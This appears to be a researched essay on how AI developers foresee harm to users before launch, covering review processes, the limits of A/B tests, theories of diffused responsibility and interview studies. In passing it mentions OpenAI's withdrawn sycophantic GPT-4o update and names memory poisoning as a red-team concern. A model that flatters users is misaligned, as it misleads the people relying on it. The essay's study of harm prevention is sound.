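# How developers of AI products anticipate harm to users, and whether it changes what ships

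## How AI product teams look for harm before launch

Companies that build AI products usually check a new feature, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, for possible harm before they release it. They worry mostly about downstream harm, which affects users or other people once the feature is in use, often far from the people who built it. The checks can include a written assessment, deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, a trial with a small share of users, and a round of approvals.

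At a large company, this is a lot of work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features (those that produce text, images or other content) between July 2025 and June 2026. The count doesn't show whether the reviews changed the features or made users better off.

### Who does the work

The product team, made up of engineers, product managers, designers and data scientists, builds the feature and owns its launch. Its members are mostly accountable for whether the product works and whether people use it. Larger companies also employ responsible-AI staff to find and reduce harms in products that other teams own. The people who look hardest for harm therefore generally have to persuade someone else to act.

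Champions are practitioners between the two groups who promote responsible-AI work, either from conviction or because their role requires it. Microsoft runs a formal programme of champions inside its product groups. Everyone else is a non-champion, usually because they have other work to do rather than because they are hostile or indifferent.

Many product teams are downstream developers, meaning they build on a model that someone else trained. They can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and redesign the interface around it, but they usually can't retrain it.

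### One feature from idea to release

Suppose a product manager at a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot notices that people often tell it about a bad day and then have to explain everything again the next morning. The manager proposes that the chatbot remember users' moods and send follow-up messages. If a user wrote on Tuesday that she dreaded Thursday's job interview, the chatbot would message her on Thursday evening to ask how it went.

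This feature is invented, but it resembles a real one. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, can already retain information about users across conversations. Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* presents that memory as a case study in getting a feature through the company's special review for sensitive uses.

At the idea stage, the product manager and the lead engineer decide whether a feature is worth building. They also choose a measure of success, such as the share of users who come back within a week. Nobody has formally looked for harm yet, but this measure will affect what the team can notice later.

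The next step is an impact assessment, a structured written account of who a system may affect, how it may harm them and what the team will do about it. The product team typically drafts it, and responsible-AI staff comment on it. At Microsoft, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and the answers automatically determine which requirements apply. Some features also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the company's Office of Responsible AI advises the team. Microsoft requires this review when a feature could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, risk significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. It handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026.

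The mood feature could plausibly qualify on the grounds of psychological injury. It would also fall under Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires techniques to prevent anthropomorphic behaviour (acting like a person) and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement. A chatbot that asks how your interview went is hard to reconcile with both requirements, so the team would have to change the design or explain why a friendly message complies.

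While building the feature, the team chooses mitigations, which are changes to the feature, its limits or its instructions that are meant to reduce a harm. Here the team might cap the messages at one a week, let users see and delete their stored moods, switch the feature off for anyone under 18, or instruct the model never to say that it missed the user. The product manager decides which mitigations to adopt, unless company policy requires one. Each has a drawback. For example, after a child safety review of MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's image generator, Microsoft's team made the filter more sensitive. The filter then also blocked some harmless pictures, but the team judged the change worthwhile.

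Then the testing starts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the checks that the company applied to updates of the models in ChatGPT, in roughly this order:

- Offline evaluations: the new model works through fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Spot checks: experienced staff spend time talking to the model to judge how it behaves.
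- Safety evaluations: the company checks whether the model meets its safety bar. For the most advanced models and for risky new product surfaces, this includes red-teaming.
- A small A/B test, and after it the decision to launch.

That procedure is for a whole model, but a team could follow much the same steps for a single feature. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully, to find weaknesses before users do. For the mood feature, red-teamers might try to plant a false memory or read another person's moods. Specialists are scarce. Microsoft's central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with those nearly 2,500 reviews over an overlapping twelve months. One operation may cover several features, so these figures don't show what share of features the team tested, but most features probably depend on their own product team for this kind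 of testing.

An A/B test is a trial in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at preferences between two answers side by side, and at patterns of use. Now imagine that the mood feature raises the share of users who return within a week. The product manager has a success on the chosen measure. But people come back to things that help them and also to things they find hard to leave, and the measure can't tell these apart. (There is also something slightly odd about counting this as a check "before launch". For the users in the trial, the feature has launched.)

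Launch review is the set of checks and approvals that a feature must pass before release. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Operate a responsible generative AI solution*, lists legal, privacy, security and accessibility reviews as the common ones. Lawyers would have many questions about this feature, because on October 28, 2026 New York's governor signed a law restricting twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. One category, as Brinsa notes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), concerns the use of something a child confided earlier. The person responsible for the product, often a senior manager, then weighs the reviewers' findings against the test results and the schedule. Companies differ in whether responsible-AI staff can stop a launch at this point or only advise against it.

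Developers often release products in stages. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May 2026 it opened Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions, only to selected American adults. A slow release would be useful for the mood feature, because some of the harms it could cause would take months to appear.

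### Malfunction, misuse and features that work

The simplest case is a malfunction, where the feature fails to do what its builders wanted. The chatbot records the wrong mood, or sends a cheerful question about a father who has since died. Copilot Health's developers worried about a similar malfunction. A user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, and an answer that ignores that possibility could be accurate in general but unsafe for that person. To reduce the risk, the developers had the system ask follow-up questions.

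Misuse occurs when someone uses the feature against another person. A controlling partner with access to the phone could read months of stored moods. An attacker could insert false information into the chatbot's memory, which security researchers call memory poisoning. Microsoft's red team now studies this technique.

A feature can also harm users while working exactly as the team designed it. A lonely user might gradually stop calling her friends even though the messages arrive on time, the tone is kind and the memory is accurate. This kind of dependence doesn't involve an error that engineers could find or an attacker that a red team could imitate, and the user may not see it as a problem either.

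Pre-launch checks have historically suited the first two cases much better. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. The company was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its release process. Microsoft's 2026 report treats emotional dependency as a risk in its own right, with the new policy and added tests for AI companionship. It is unclear whether anyone can measure dependency well in the weeks before a launch.

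The line between a bug and a design problem is not always clear. If a follow-up message appears on a locked phone and a colleague reads it, one engineer might call it a bug and another might say that notifications work that way. The classification matters because a bug goes to someone who has to fix it, while an objection to the design goes to the people who wanted it.

### From concern to a better outcome

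The claim that looking for harm protects users needs evidence for a chain of five steps. For dependence on the mood feature, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Developers care about the harm.** Someone on the team thinks it would be bad if users came to lean on the messages, and thinks it is partly the team's business.
2. **They name it.** The assessment says that lonely users may replace friends with the chatbot. A phrase like "possible wellbeing impact" would be too vague to act on.
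3. **They propose a mitigation.** A designer suggests at most one message a week.
4. **They change the feature.** The cap is in the version that ships, and it survives the next A/B test, when two messages a week turn out to bring more people back.
5. **Users fare better.** Lonely users of the capped version end up less dependent than they would have been without the cap.

Evidence that one step happened does not show that the next one did. An engineer can care about a harm but have no say in what ships, and an assessment can describe a harm but never be read again. Organisational researchers use the word decoupling for cases where a company's formal policies and procedures do not affect what it does. A decoupled company can document harms and propose mitigations thoroughly while its features ship unchanged. The final step, whether a mitigation helps users, is the hardest to establish because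 it requires a comparison with users who did not get the mitigation, on a measure of how they are doing rather than how often they return.

Tracing a product change back to a harm assessment can also give the assessment too much credit. A company may cap messages because of a lawsuit or a new statute, without any developer having worried about users becoming dependent. And some of the most effective foresight is probably never documented. If a product manager drops an idea because a colleague at lunch says it sounds creepy, concern about harm has changed what ships.

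### What researchers have studied

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the academic evidence. It covers 161 studies of people who build or govern AI systems in companies. The two earliest studies date from 2019, and 49 appeared in 2024.

Interviews are the most common method in the review, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers and average 201 respondents, though the sizes vary widely and several surveys reached about 1,000. Workshops appear in 26 papers, with about a dozen people each, and 18 of those papers also used interviews. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they do their ordinary work, and two ran controlled experiments.

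Nearly all of the 161 studies provide their most direct evidence on the first three of the five steps, because of the methods they use. An interviewer can ask the mood feature's engineer whether dependence worried her and what became of the worry. Her answer is informative, but it is shaped by her memory, her wish to appear decent and perhaps her employer's rules on what she may discuss. A survey can show how common such answers are. In a workshop, researchers can see whether people manage to name a harm and think of a mitigation, though usually without a real deadline. To see whether a feature changes, researchers need to observe work inside the company or have records of the product before and after. They also need a comparison group to show that a particular tool or procedure made the difference.

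The sample tilts towards the United States, though how far is unclear. Deng and colleagues report in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, include American participants, and in another that 38.42% of studies recruited in the United States. These figures can't both be right as they stand, but either would make Americans the largest group. Only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria. Being this close to the subject means they know the field unusually well, but it is also a reason to want evidence from other people.

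A larger limitation is that the search ended in August 2025 and most of the studies concern older, predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications or rank search results. The authors say it remains unclear whether those findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A chatbot that remembers moods belongs to the category with the fewest studies.

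The review also left out case studies that did not gather evidence from human participants through methods such as interviews or surveys. This rule is sensible for a review of how practitioners work, but it would exclude a company's own account of a failed launch, or a before-and-after record of a feature, from the 161 studies. Those are among the few sources that can show that a product changed.

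## Why harm to users is hard to foresee and easy to disown

Most of the theories researchers use to explain why developers miss or ignore harm are older than today's chatbots, and several came out of work on governments, power stations and wars. They disagree about what stops concern from leading to a better outcome. Some imply that developers can't identify a harm early enough to do much about it, others that developers could identify it but don't see it as their responsibility. A better checklist might help an engineer who hasn't thought of a harm, but it would do little for one who has and considers it someone else's job.

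### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, changing it has become slow and expensive. His case studies included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

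The same thing can happen to a single feature, such as the hypothetical chatbot memory that stores users' moods and sends follow-up messages. At the idea stage, the team could drop the messages after one awkward meeting, but no lonely user has received one yet, so nobody has evidence that they foster dependence. A year after launch there may be good evidence, but by then the feature has stored the moods of millions of people, a second team has built birthday reminders on the same memory, and the finance department is counting on the extra visits.

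Collingridge used the term "control cost", which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. The technical part of that cost is often tiny for software, unlike for a power station, because an engineer can switch off a feature in minutes, but the rest may not be. If some users have come to rely on the evening message, withdrawing it could hurt them, so their reliance is a harm that makes its own remedy harder to apply. Developers may also have little time to act before users become reliant. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that the technology changes so fast that systems are likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

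Collingridge still thought some control was possible, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, move in small steps, and prefer choices whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. (Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite his dilemma but engage much less with his answers.) A product team could follow this advice by releasing the mood feature to a few users first and not letting other features depend on it until the team knows more. But Collingridge thought competition gets in the way, because rivals end up improving the same design instead of exploring alternatives.

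Another reason not to take the dilemma too literally is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues from forty years of mostly environmental regulation. A new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators can work out what to control, even if they usually act late. Regulators have struggled more where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or where its capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

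A chatbot that remembers moods seems to fit both descriptions, so one would expect its developers to be fairly good at anticipating a leak of stored moods, which resembles other data leaks, and poor at anticipating users' dependence on the chatbot. One would also expect them to make many of their harm-related changes after launch, by adding limits to a design they no longer want to rethink.

### Failures of imagination

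The developers Collingridge describes lack information early on because it doesn't exist yet. But developers also miss harms they could have worked out from what they already knew. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) calls this a "failure of imagination", a phrase borrowed from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It means imagining the future in too little detail to foresee what happens.

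In 2020 NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible misuse and the consequences of failure. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 accepted papers that were already public. Some authors took "harm" to mean war or mass disaster, or an obstacle to deploying the technology. Others left the ethical questions to engineers who might later use the method. One team called its work "academic in nature" and saw no foreseeable risks in sensitive fields. Better statements named particular people, such as crowd workers who might lose paid annotation jobs.

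Intelligent people write so little partly because they look for harm in familiar categories. Research on computational harm had concentrated on systems that unfairly deny people something, such as a loan, and on systems that demean or misrepresent a group. Dependence on a chatbot fits neither category. Boyarskaya and colleagues add that checklists can make this worse, since a general list may teach people to look only for what is on it. They want developers to ask who could be affected (including people who never use the system), how much control those people have, and in what circumstances the harm would occur. For the mood feature, these questions might lead developers to consider a friend whom the user no longer calls, or a father whose illness the user has described to the chatbot.

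The study can't show how often the real obstacle is a failure to imagine harm. The three researchers present that explanation as a conjecture and give no counts for their themes. The people who wrote the statements were researchers submitting papers, and a bland statement could equally come from an author who had imagined a harm but preferred not to point it out to reviewers.

Still, the conjecture can be tested. If imagination is the obstacle, developers who consider particular people and situations should name harms they would otherwise have missed, and then act on them. If they name more harms but ship the same feature, something other than imagination is the obstacle.

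### What an A/B test can detect

Foresight would matter less if a trial could catch the harms the team failed to imagine. It's possible to calculate how large a trial would have to be to catch a rare harm.

The harm rates here are invented. Suppose that on the old version of a chatbot, 1 user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm in any given week, and that a new version doubles the rate to 2 in 100,000. The team runs an A/B test for a week, with equal numbers of users on each version. A standard approximation for rare events gives the number of users it needs:

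n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of users in each arm, meaning each of the two groups.
- p₁ and p₂ are the weekly probabilities of harm on the old and new versions, here 0.00001 and 0.00002.
- p₁ + p₂ represents the noise. When an event is rare, the random variation in how many people suffer it grows with the number expected.
- (p₁ − p₂)² represents the signal. It is the gap that the team wants to detect, squared, so small gaps are very expensive to find.
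- 7.84 comes from two conventions about error. At the 5% level, the team accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the versions are equally harmful, and this requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. (A standard error is the typical amount by which luck alone moves the measured gap.) With 80% power, the team has an 80% chance of noticing a doubling that is real, which adds 0.84. The sum is 2.8, and 2.8 squared is 7.84.

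Dividing the sum of the two rates (0.00003) by the squared gap (0.0000000001) gives 300,000, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives 2,352,000. So the team needs about 2.35 million users in each arm, or 4.7 million altogether. With that many, it would expect about 24 people to suffer the harm on the old version and 47 on the new one. With 100,000 users in each arm, it would expect one and two, a difference too small to tell apart from chance.

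Most downstream developers don't have the 4.7 million users the test needs, but the largest companies do. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, so the test would need about 0.4% of them. But at that scale, even the original rate of 1 in 100,000 means 12,000 people affected a week, and the doubled rate means 24,000. An engineer could watch several thousand people use the feature without seeing anyone affected.

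Smaller increases take much larger experiments to detect. If the new version raised the rate by 10% instead of doubling it, the same formula gives about 165 million users per arm. The experiment would need more than a quarter of OpenAI's users to detect a change that harms an extra 1,200 people every week.

An A/B test can show that a new version causes a harm only if the team measures that harm, and the team has to think of the harm before it can measure it. A chatbot company can easily record that a user came back, but it usually won't learn that she went to hospital. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 had looked favourable on the measures the company was using. Adding measures also produces more false alarms. A team that tracks twenty separate harms at the 5% significance level should expect about one apparent difference even if the new version is harmless.

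Slow harms are even harder to detect, because adding users doesn't help. If a harm occurs at a steady weekly rate, a longer test helps, and four weeks of data would cut the number of users needed to roughly 590,000 per arm. But if dependence takes three months to develop and the test lasts two weeks, the harm is equally rare in both arms during the test. That makes p₁ − p₂ zero, so the formula divides by zero and no number of users is large enough.

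The team could keep some users on the old version for six months and compare the two groups at the end. But few product managers will want to withhold a feature that appears to be succeeding, and once everyone has the new version, there is no comparison group. The data can also mislead, because users who feel worse may leave and drop out of the figures.

### Many hands

Suppose evidence eventually shows that the mood feature has made some lonely users more isolated. It may still be unclear who is responsible. A designer wrote the warm phrases, an engineer built the memory, a product manager chose to measure success by the share of users who returned, a reviewer approved the launch, and another company trained the underlying model. Each contributed to the harm, probably without intending it.

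The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He described it for public officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and extended it to large organisations in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. In an organisation, almost everyone can find a reason why they don't meet these conditions.

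Thompson thinks people escape responsibility too easily by saying "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In a company this is often true, because another engineer would have built the same feature. But if the excuse works for one engineer, it also works for her replacement and everyone after that, so nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to do the same.

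Thompson is similarly strict about ignorance as an excuse. To be responsible, an executive needn't have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Describing the outcome precisely also makes it easier to identify who was responsible. Nobody in particular may have caused "the loneliness of our users", but somebody decided not to cap the messages. Even so, Thompson concedes that after a disaster, everyone's individual faults can together seem much smaller than the damage.

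In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, where the hands include outside programmers whose software a company reuses. She named three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it in the terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning.

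Developers' claim that errors are inevitable has become harder to dispute. In older software, it was often a way to avoid blame, but it is now partly true because a statistical model will make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed cancer as expected. Reuse also adds to the number of people involved, because a downstream developer builds on a trained model that many others helped make. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem.

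If the problem of many hands explains what happens in product teams, developers should readily agree that a harm is real but say that another party should deal with it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, both heard versions of this in interviews.

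### Moral disengagement

Thompson's problem mainly affects people who want to assign responsibility. The psychologist Albert Bandura was interested in how the people doing the harm feel about it. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates those standards. People normally hold back from hurting others because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But they can switch off this self-condemnation while keeping their standards, which is how considerate people come to do harmful things.

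Bandura was writing about massacres, executions and arms dealing, so some care is needed in carrying his ideas over to an office. Six of his eight mechanisms seem to apply to product teams:

- Diffusion of responsibility: an organisation divides the work into small jobs that each look harmless, and people turn their attention to doing their own job efficiently. The engineer who improves the chatbot's memory thinks about accuracy.
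- Displacement of responsibility: people feel that whoever authorised an action owns its results. A completed launch review could have this effect on the team ("legal signed off"). Bandura adds that people in authority often avoid asking questions whose answers they don't want.
- Euphemistic labelling: a team talks about "stickiness" when it means that users find the product hard to leave. Bandura includes sentences that omit the person who acted, as in "the limit was removed".
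- Moral justification: the feature relieves loneliness, so objecting to it seems unkind.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: suffering has less effect on people who can't see it, and a developer may never meet a user whom the feature has harmed.
- Attribution of blame: the user should have known better than to rely on a chatbot.

The remaining two are comparison with something worse and dehumanisation. Developers could certainly use the first, for example by pointing out that a rival's chatbot has no limits at all. Dehumanisation seems unlikely in a team that wants its users to be happy.

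Bandura's experimental evidence is about deliberate cruelty. In a 1975 study, he and two colleagues told participants to punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks, which were not real. Participants chose stronger shocks when a group shared responsibility for the level than when each person set it alone. Bandura also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which fewer people obeyed orders to hurt someone as the victim's suffering became more visible.

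These people knew they were supposed to be causing pain, but the mood feature's engineer probably believes she is helping, and for many users she may be right. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) is closer to her situation because it examines industries whose products or production practices damage people's health. It finds the same mechanisms there, based partly on internal documents. But it chose industries already known to be harmful, so it can't show how common disengagement is among companies in general.

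If Bandura is right, the same developer would take user dependence more seriously after spending an afternoon with a user who has stopped calling friends than after seeing it as a percentage on a slide.

It is hard to distinguish disengagement from many hands based on what developers say. An engineer who says that user dependence is the policy team's problem might be excusing herself, or she might be accurately describing who is responsible for it. A better test would be to assign her the problem and give her the authority to change the feature. If the trouble was unclear responsibility, she should now act. If it was disengagement, she may give another reason not to act, such as that users chose this freely or that the evidence isn't very strong.

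### Who gets the credit

A team can also fail to prevent a harm that everyone on it foresees, takes responsibility for and feels bad about, if the company rewards them for something else. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete and immediate, and to go to identifiable parties, while the harms tend to be unanticipated, delayed and spread across many people.

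Product teams seem likely to follow this pattern. If the mood feature brings more users back within a week, the company measures the increase and credits it to the team, and the product manager can mention it at her next performance review. Any dependence develops over months, when users may also lose jobs, have break-ins, fall ill or use other apps, so it is hard to trace to the feature. No dashboard shows it, and by the time someone has good evidence, the manager may be working on another product.

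If this argument is right, developers will adopt mitigations that don't affect the success measure, such as a page where users can delete their stored moods, and resist those that lower it, such as a cap of one message a week. This should hold even where everyone cares about users.

Uncertainty makes the pressure stronger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and the fleet takes too many. A launch meeting could go the same way, because nobody there knows how many users will become dependent, and most people at the meeting have some reason to prefer a low number. A written assessment is supposed to correct for this, but formal assessments of technologies and environmental impacts have rarely guided decisions in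 advance as intended. They have often shifted to easier questions or become largely procedural.

This argument comes from environmental policy, though, and is not evidence about AI teams. Companies also have incentives to avoid harm, because a lawsuit, a hostile news story or a law like New York's can turn a diffuse harm into a definite loss for them. But that loss falls on the company as a whole, and possibly on a different department, so the team may not change its behaviour unless senior managers pass the loss on to it.

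### When dividing responsibility works

Some of this is defensible, because large groups can't build anything without dividing responsibility. Since the 1970s programmers have split large systems into modules, so that one person can use a part without understanding everything inside it. Widder and Nafus explain that this lets organisations match people's skills to tasks and is meant to speed up the work, though studies of the benefits have had mixed results.

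A product may well be safer if each company involved looks after what it knows best and can control than if everyone tries to anticipate every harm, which would mostly produce long forms full of guesses. The company that trained a model knows what data went into it, and the downstream developer knows whether its users are accountants or teenagers. An engineer who says "that's not my job" may be describing an arrangement that works. Widder and Nafus criticize modular thinking, but they also object to checklists that assume developers can see and control the whole system.

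The reply is strongest when a harm can be traced to a specific part of the product. If an attack plants false memories in the chatbot, for example, the people who built its memory feature are the right people to fix it.

Harm is especially hard to foresee and easy to disown when it comes from a combination of parts. Imagine that one team stores moods accurately, another delivers the messages on time, and a third gives the chatbot a warm personality. Each part passes its own tests, but a lonely user becomes dependent on the combined product. Something similar can happen between companies. If the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't specify which uses it is suitable for, the maker and the downstream developer can each reasonably believe that the other has checked.

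Thompson's solution is to appoint overseers responsible for finding faults in how an organisation divides its work, and for changing the structure or recommending changes before the next failure. He admits the irony of adding more hands, though their duties would be more precisely defined. The overseers need to be both knowledgeable and independent, and he thinks these requirements can conflict because the best information about an organisation comes from friends inside it. Responsible-AI staff could easily face the same difficulty. If they sit with the product team, they will hear about the mood feature while it is still easy to change, but they may find it harder to tell their colleagues not to launch it.

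## What developers say in interviews about their responsibility

Developers interviewed about harm usually agree that AI products can hurt people, but they are much less sure that preventing the harm is their job. Some researchers think these developers are describing their working conditions accurately, while others think they are making excuses.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI and asked them about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. All but one identified as men. The interviewees consistently acknowledged harms, but nearly always considered fixing them a job for people outside their own team.

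Some developers said they had no control over how customers used their products. One engineer compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment. A customer might turn the pipe into gun barrels, and he didn't know how he could stop that "because I didn't make the gun". Another knew his present clients well, but expected to lose track of who his clients were if his company released its framework publicly and gained 10,000 more.

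Other developers lacked the knowledge to answer. A student building cancer-detection software had never seen the X-ray machine that produced his images, so he couldn't judge how its settings affected his data. An engineer who had to complete a privacy questionnaire found that only the IT department could answer its questions about secure storage.

Some developers hadn't been assigned this work. One participant had no time for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher, whose job involved talking to customers, left his company's ethics assessments to the engineers because "it was not my role", though he suspected that someone who talked to customers might fill them in better.

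### Why responsibility keeps moving along the chain

The participants saw AI development as a chain. People near the top build general tools that could be used almost anywhere, while people near the bottom fit a system to a particular use, so they can see possible harms more easily and have more control over them. Yet even the people closest to users passed responsibility on to others.

One engineer assembled translation demos from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it came from an open-source project, and he expected whoever deployed the service to know about bias and deal with it. Yet he had chosen the framework and could have checked it for problems. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the people using his software, which let him "turn a blind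 eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its process so that he would join fewer customer conversations.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modular software. They think engineers who are used to ignoring whatever lies outside their own module come to ignore the people their software might harm. This is plausible, but the interviews can't show that modular programming causes the attitude. Employees of a large insurance company might talk in much the same way without working on modular software. Widder and Nafus also mention profit as an influence.

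Their argument helps explain which harms get attention. Nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, and several discussed bias that they could measure inside a model. One researcher who worked for the military worried more about mathematical bias in cyber weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at. A team can't measure users' dependence on a chatbot inside one module.

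Work that doesn't fit neatly into a module often goes to people with little influence. Some teams had contractors write their model cards, which describe a model's data, limits and intended uses. Contractors on short assignments can describe problems but have little power to make the team fix them.

### Answering for harm from where you stand

Widder and Nafus instead favour "located accountability", an idea from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with technology. In this view, people should answer for harm from their actual position, using what they know, what they can change, and their relationships with others who build or use the system. Their responsibility extends beyond their own code, although they don't have to predict every use.

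For example, the engineer who builds the memory for the mood feature knows that the memory can't distinguish a bad day at work from a bereavement, even though she can't foresee how millions of people will feel about the chatbot. She can tell this to the team that writes the follow-up messages, and that team can tell her which messages users answer late at night. Either team might then see a problem that neither had noticed alone.

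Widder and Nafus suggest that companies treat a model card as unfinished, so that later users of the model can add the problems they find. Customers could also question suppliers about consent and about the pay of the workers who labelled the data, as buyers of physical goods often do. They concede that ethics might remain a secondary concern even with stronger links between suppliers and customers. Sharing knowledge also doesn't settle who decides when two teams disagree about a launch.

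A more radical option is to give up modular development and build each system with the people who will use it. In one reported project, the researcher Mary Gray and community health workers in North Carolina met weekly for 19 months while creating a patient intake form. It would be hard to build a general-purpose chatbot this way.

Participants from two teams described changing their products out of concern about harm. If their accounts are right, they had already used the partial control that located accountability involves. One team removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is this?). Customers could still train a recognition model themselves, but it took more work. Another team, which built a body scanner, held exercises to imagine how someone might have a bad experience with it. Its members scanned their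 own bodies, shared some very personal reactions, and changed the design after pilot studies.

### Awareness without action

Regulators in health care may come to depend on developers accepting responsibility, so it is useful to ask how many do. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) describes an apparent shift towards regulation that relies heavily on companies regulating themselves.

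In 40 interviews published in 2024, American developers of health-care prediction tools ranged from accepting responsibility to deflecting it. About 70% made statements that the researchers classed as moral engagement. But most of those statements showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. In a smaller number, the speaker accepted responsibility for the issue, connected it to personal values, dealt with a conflict of interest or saw an opportunity to act. The researchers also found eight kinds of moral disengagement, in which developers minimised a harm or said that preventing it was up to somebody else.

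The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about products. A developer can recognise that a prediction tool might fail some patients and still assume that the hospital will catch its mistakes. *This is Just a Prototype*, an earlier interview study of startup-like software projects, found much the same gap. The developers it interviewed felt most responsible for finding bugs and meeting project goals. They raised ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but those concerns didn't affect how they worked.

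Developers who call themselves accountable may mean different things by it. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 AI developers. Those who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance. Such a developer could sincerely call herself accountable for the mood feature and mean that she had tested its memory thoroughly.

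These attitudes can change, though. In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues studied 69 professionals doing creative work on AI and found that surprises during the work led them to imagine its distant consequences. In what the paper calls bright imagining, people separated moral issues from developing the idea and left them to systematic safeguards. In dark imagining, people turned moral concerns into constraints that could shape the idea itself.

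A designer of the mood feature who engages in bright imagining might write the warmest messages she can and rely on a separate safety system to spot users in trouble. If she started by picturing a user who talks to nobody else, she might write messages that encourage him to ring a friend. But Hagtvedt and colleagues report an association, and the causation could run in either direction. Developers who already build in safeguards may find it easier to talk about dark futures.

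Some evidence suggests that a change of perspective alters how developers talk. In group design exercises in *Machine learning for precision medicine*, machine-learning developers at first discussed patients mainly in terms of the data that their care produced. When a later task had them imagine themselves in the situation, they began to say "I". This fits Bandura's view that people find it easier to disregard harm to those they can't see. The exercises don't show that the developers later built anything differently, and they didn't directly compare imagining oneself as a patient with imagining someone else.

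### Disagreement within one company

Developers at different companies may give different answers about responsibility because their employers organise the work differently. Interviews at one large multinational technology company partly avoid this problem. Between 2020 and 2021, researchers spoke to 63 employees there, including people in AI research, design, marketing, law and human resources. They asked who was responsible for AI, and deliberately left "responsible" undefined. The analysis uses 56 passages from 27 of the interviews.

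The employees still disagreed about who was responsible. Some thought everyone who supplied data, built a model or used it shared the responsibility. Others wanted each part of a system to have its own owner. Many wanted to know who was ultimately responsible, but their answers ranged across the engineers, the product owner, the people who deployed the system and the chief executive. Several didn't know. Differences between the company's products may explain some of this disagreement, but a user harmed by one of those products would have struggled to find the right person to complain to.

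Staff turnover made matters worse. Employees described products that had no owner after the people who built them moved on. Engineers also had little reason to stay involved, because returning to an old system meant debugging it when they would rather build something new. This is a particular problem for harms that emerge slowly, because by the time there is evidence of them, the people who understand the design may no longer be responsible for fixing it.

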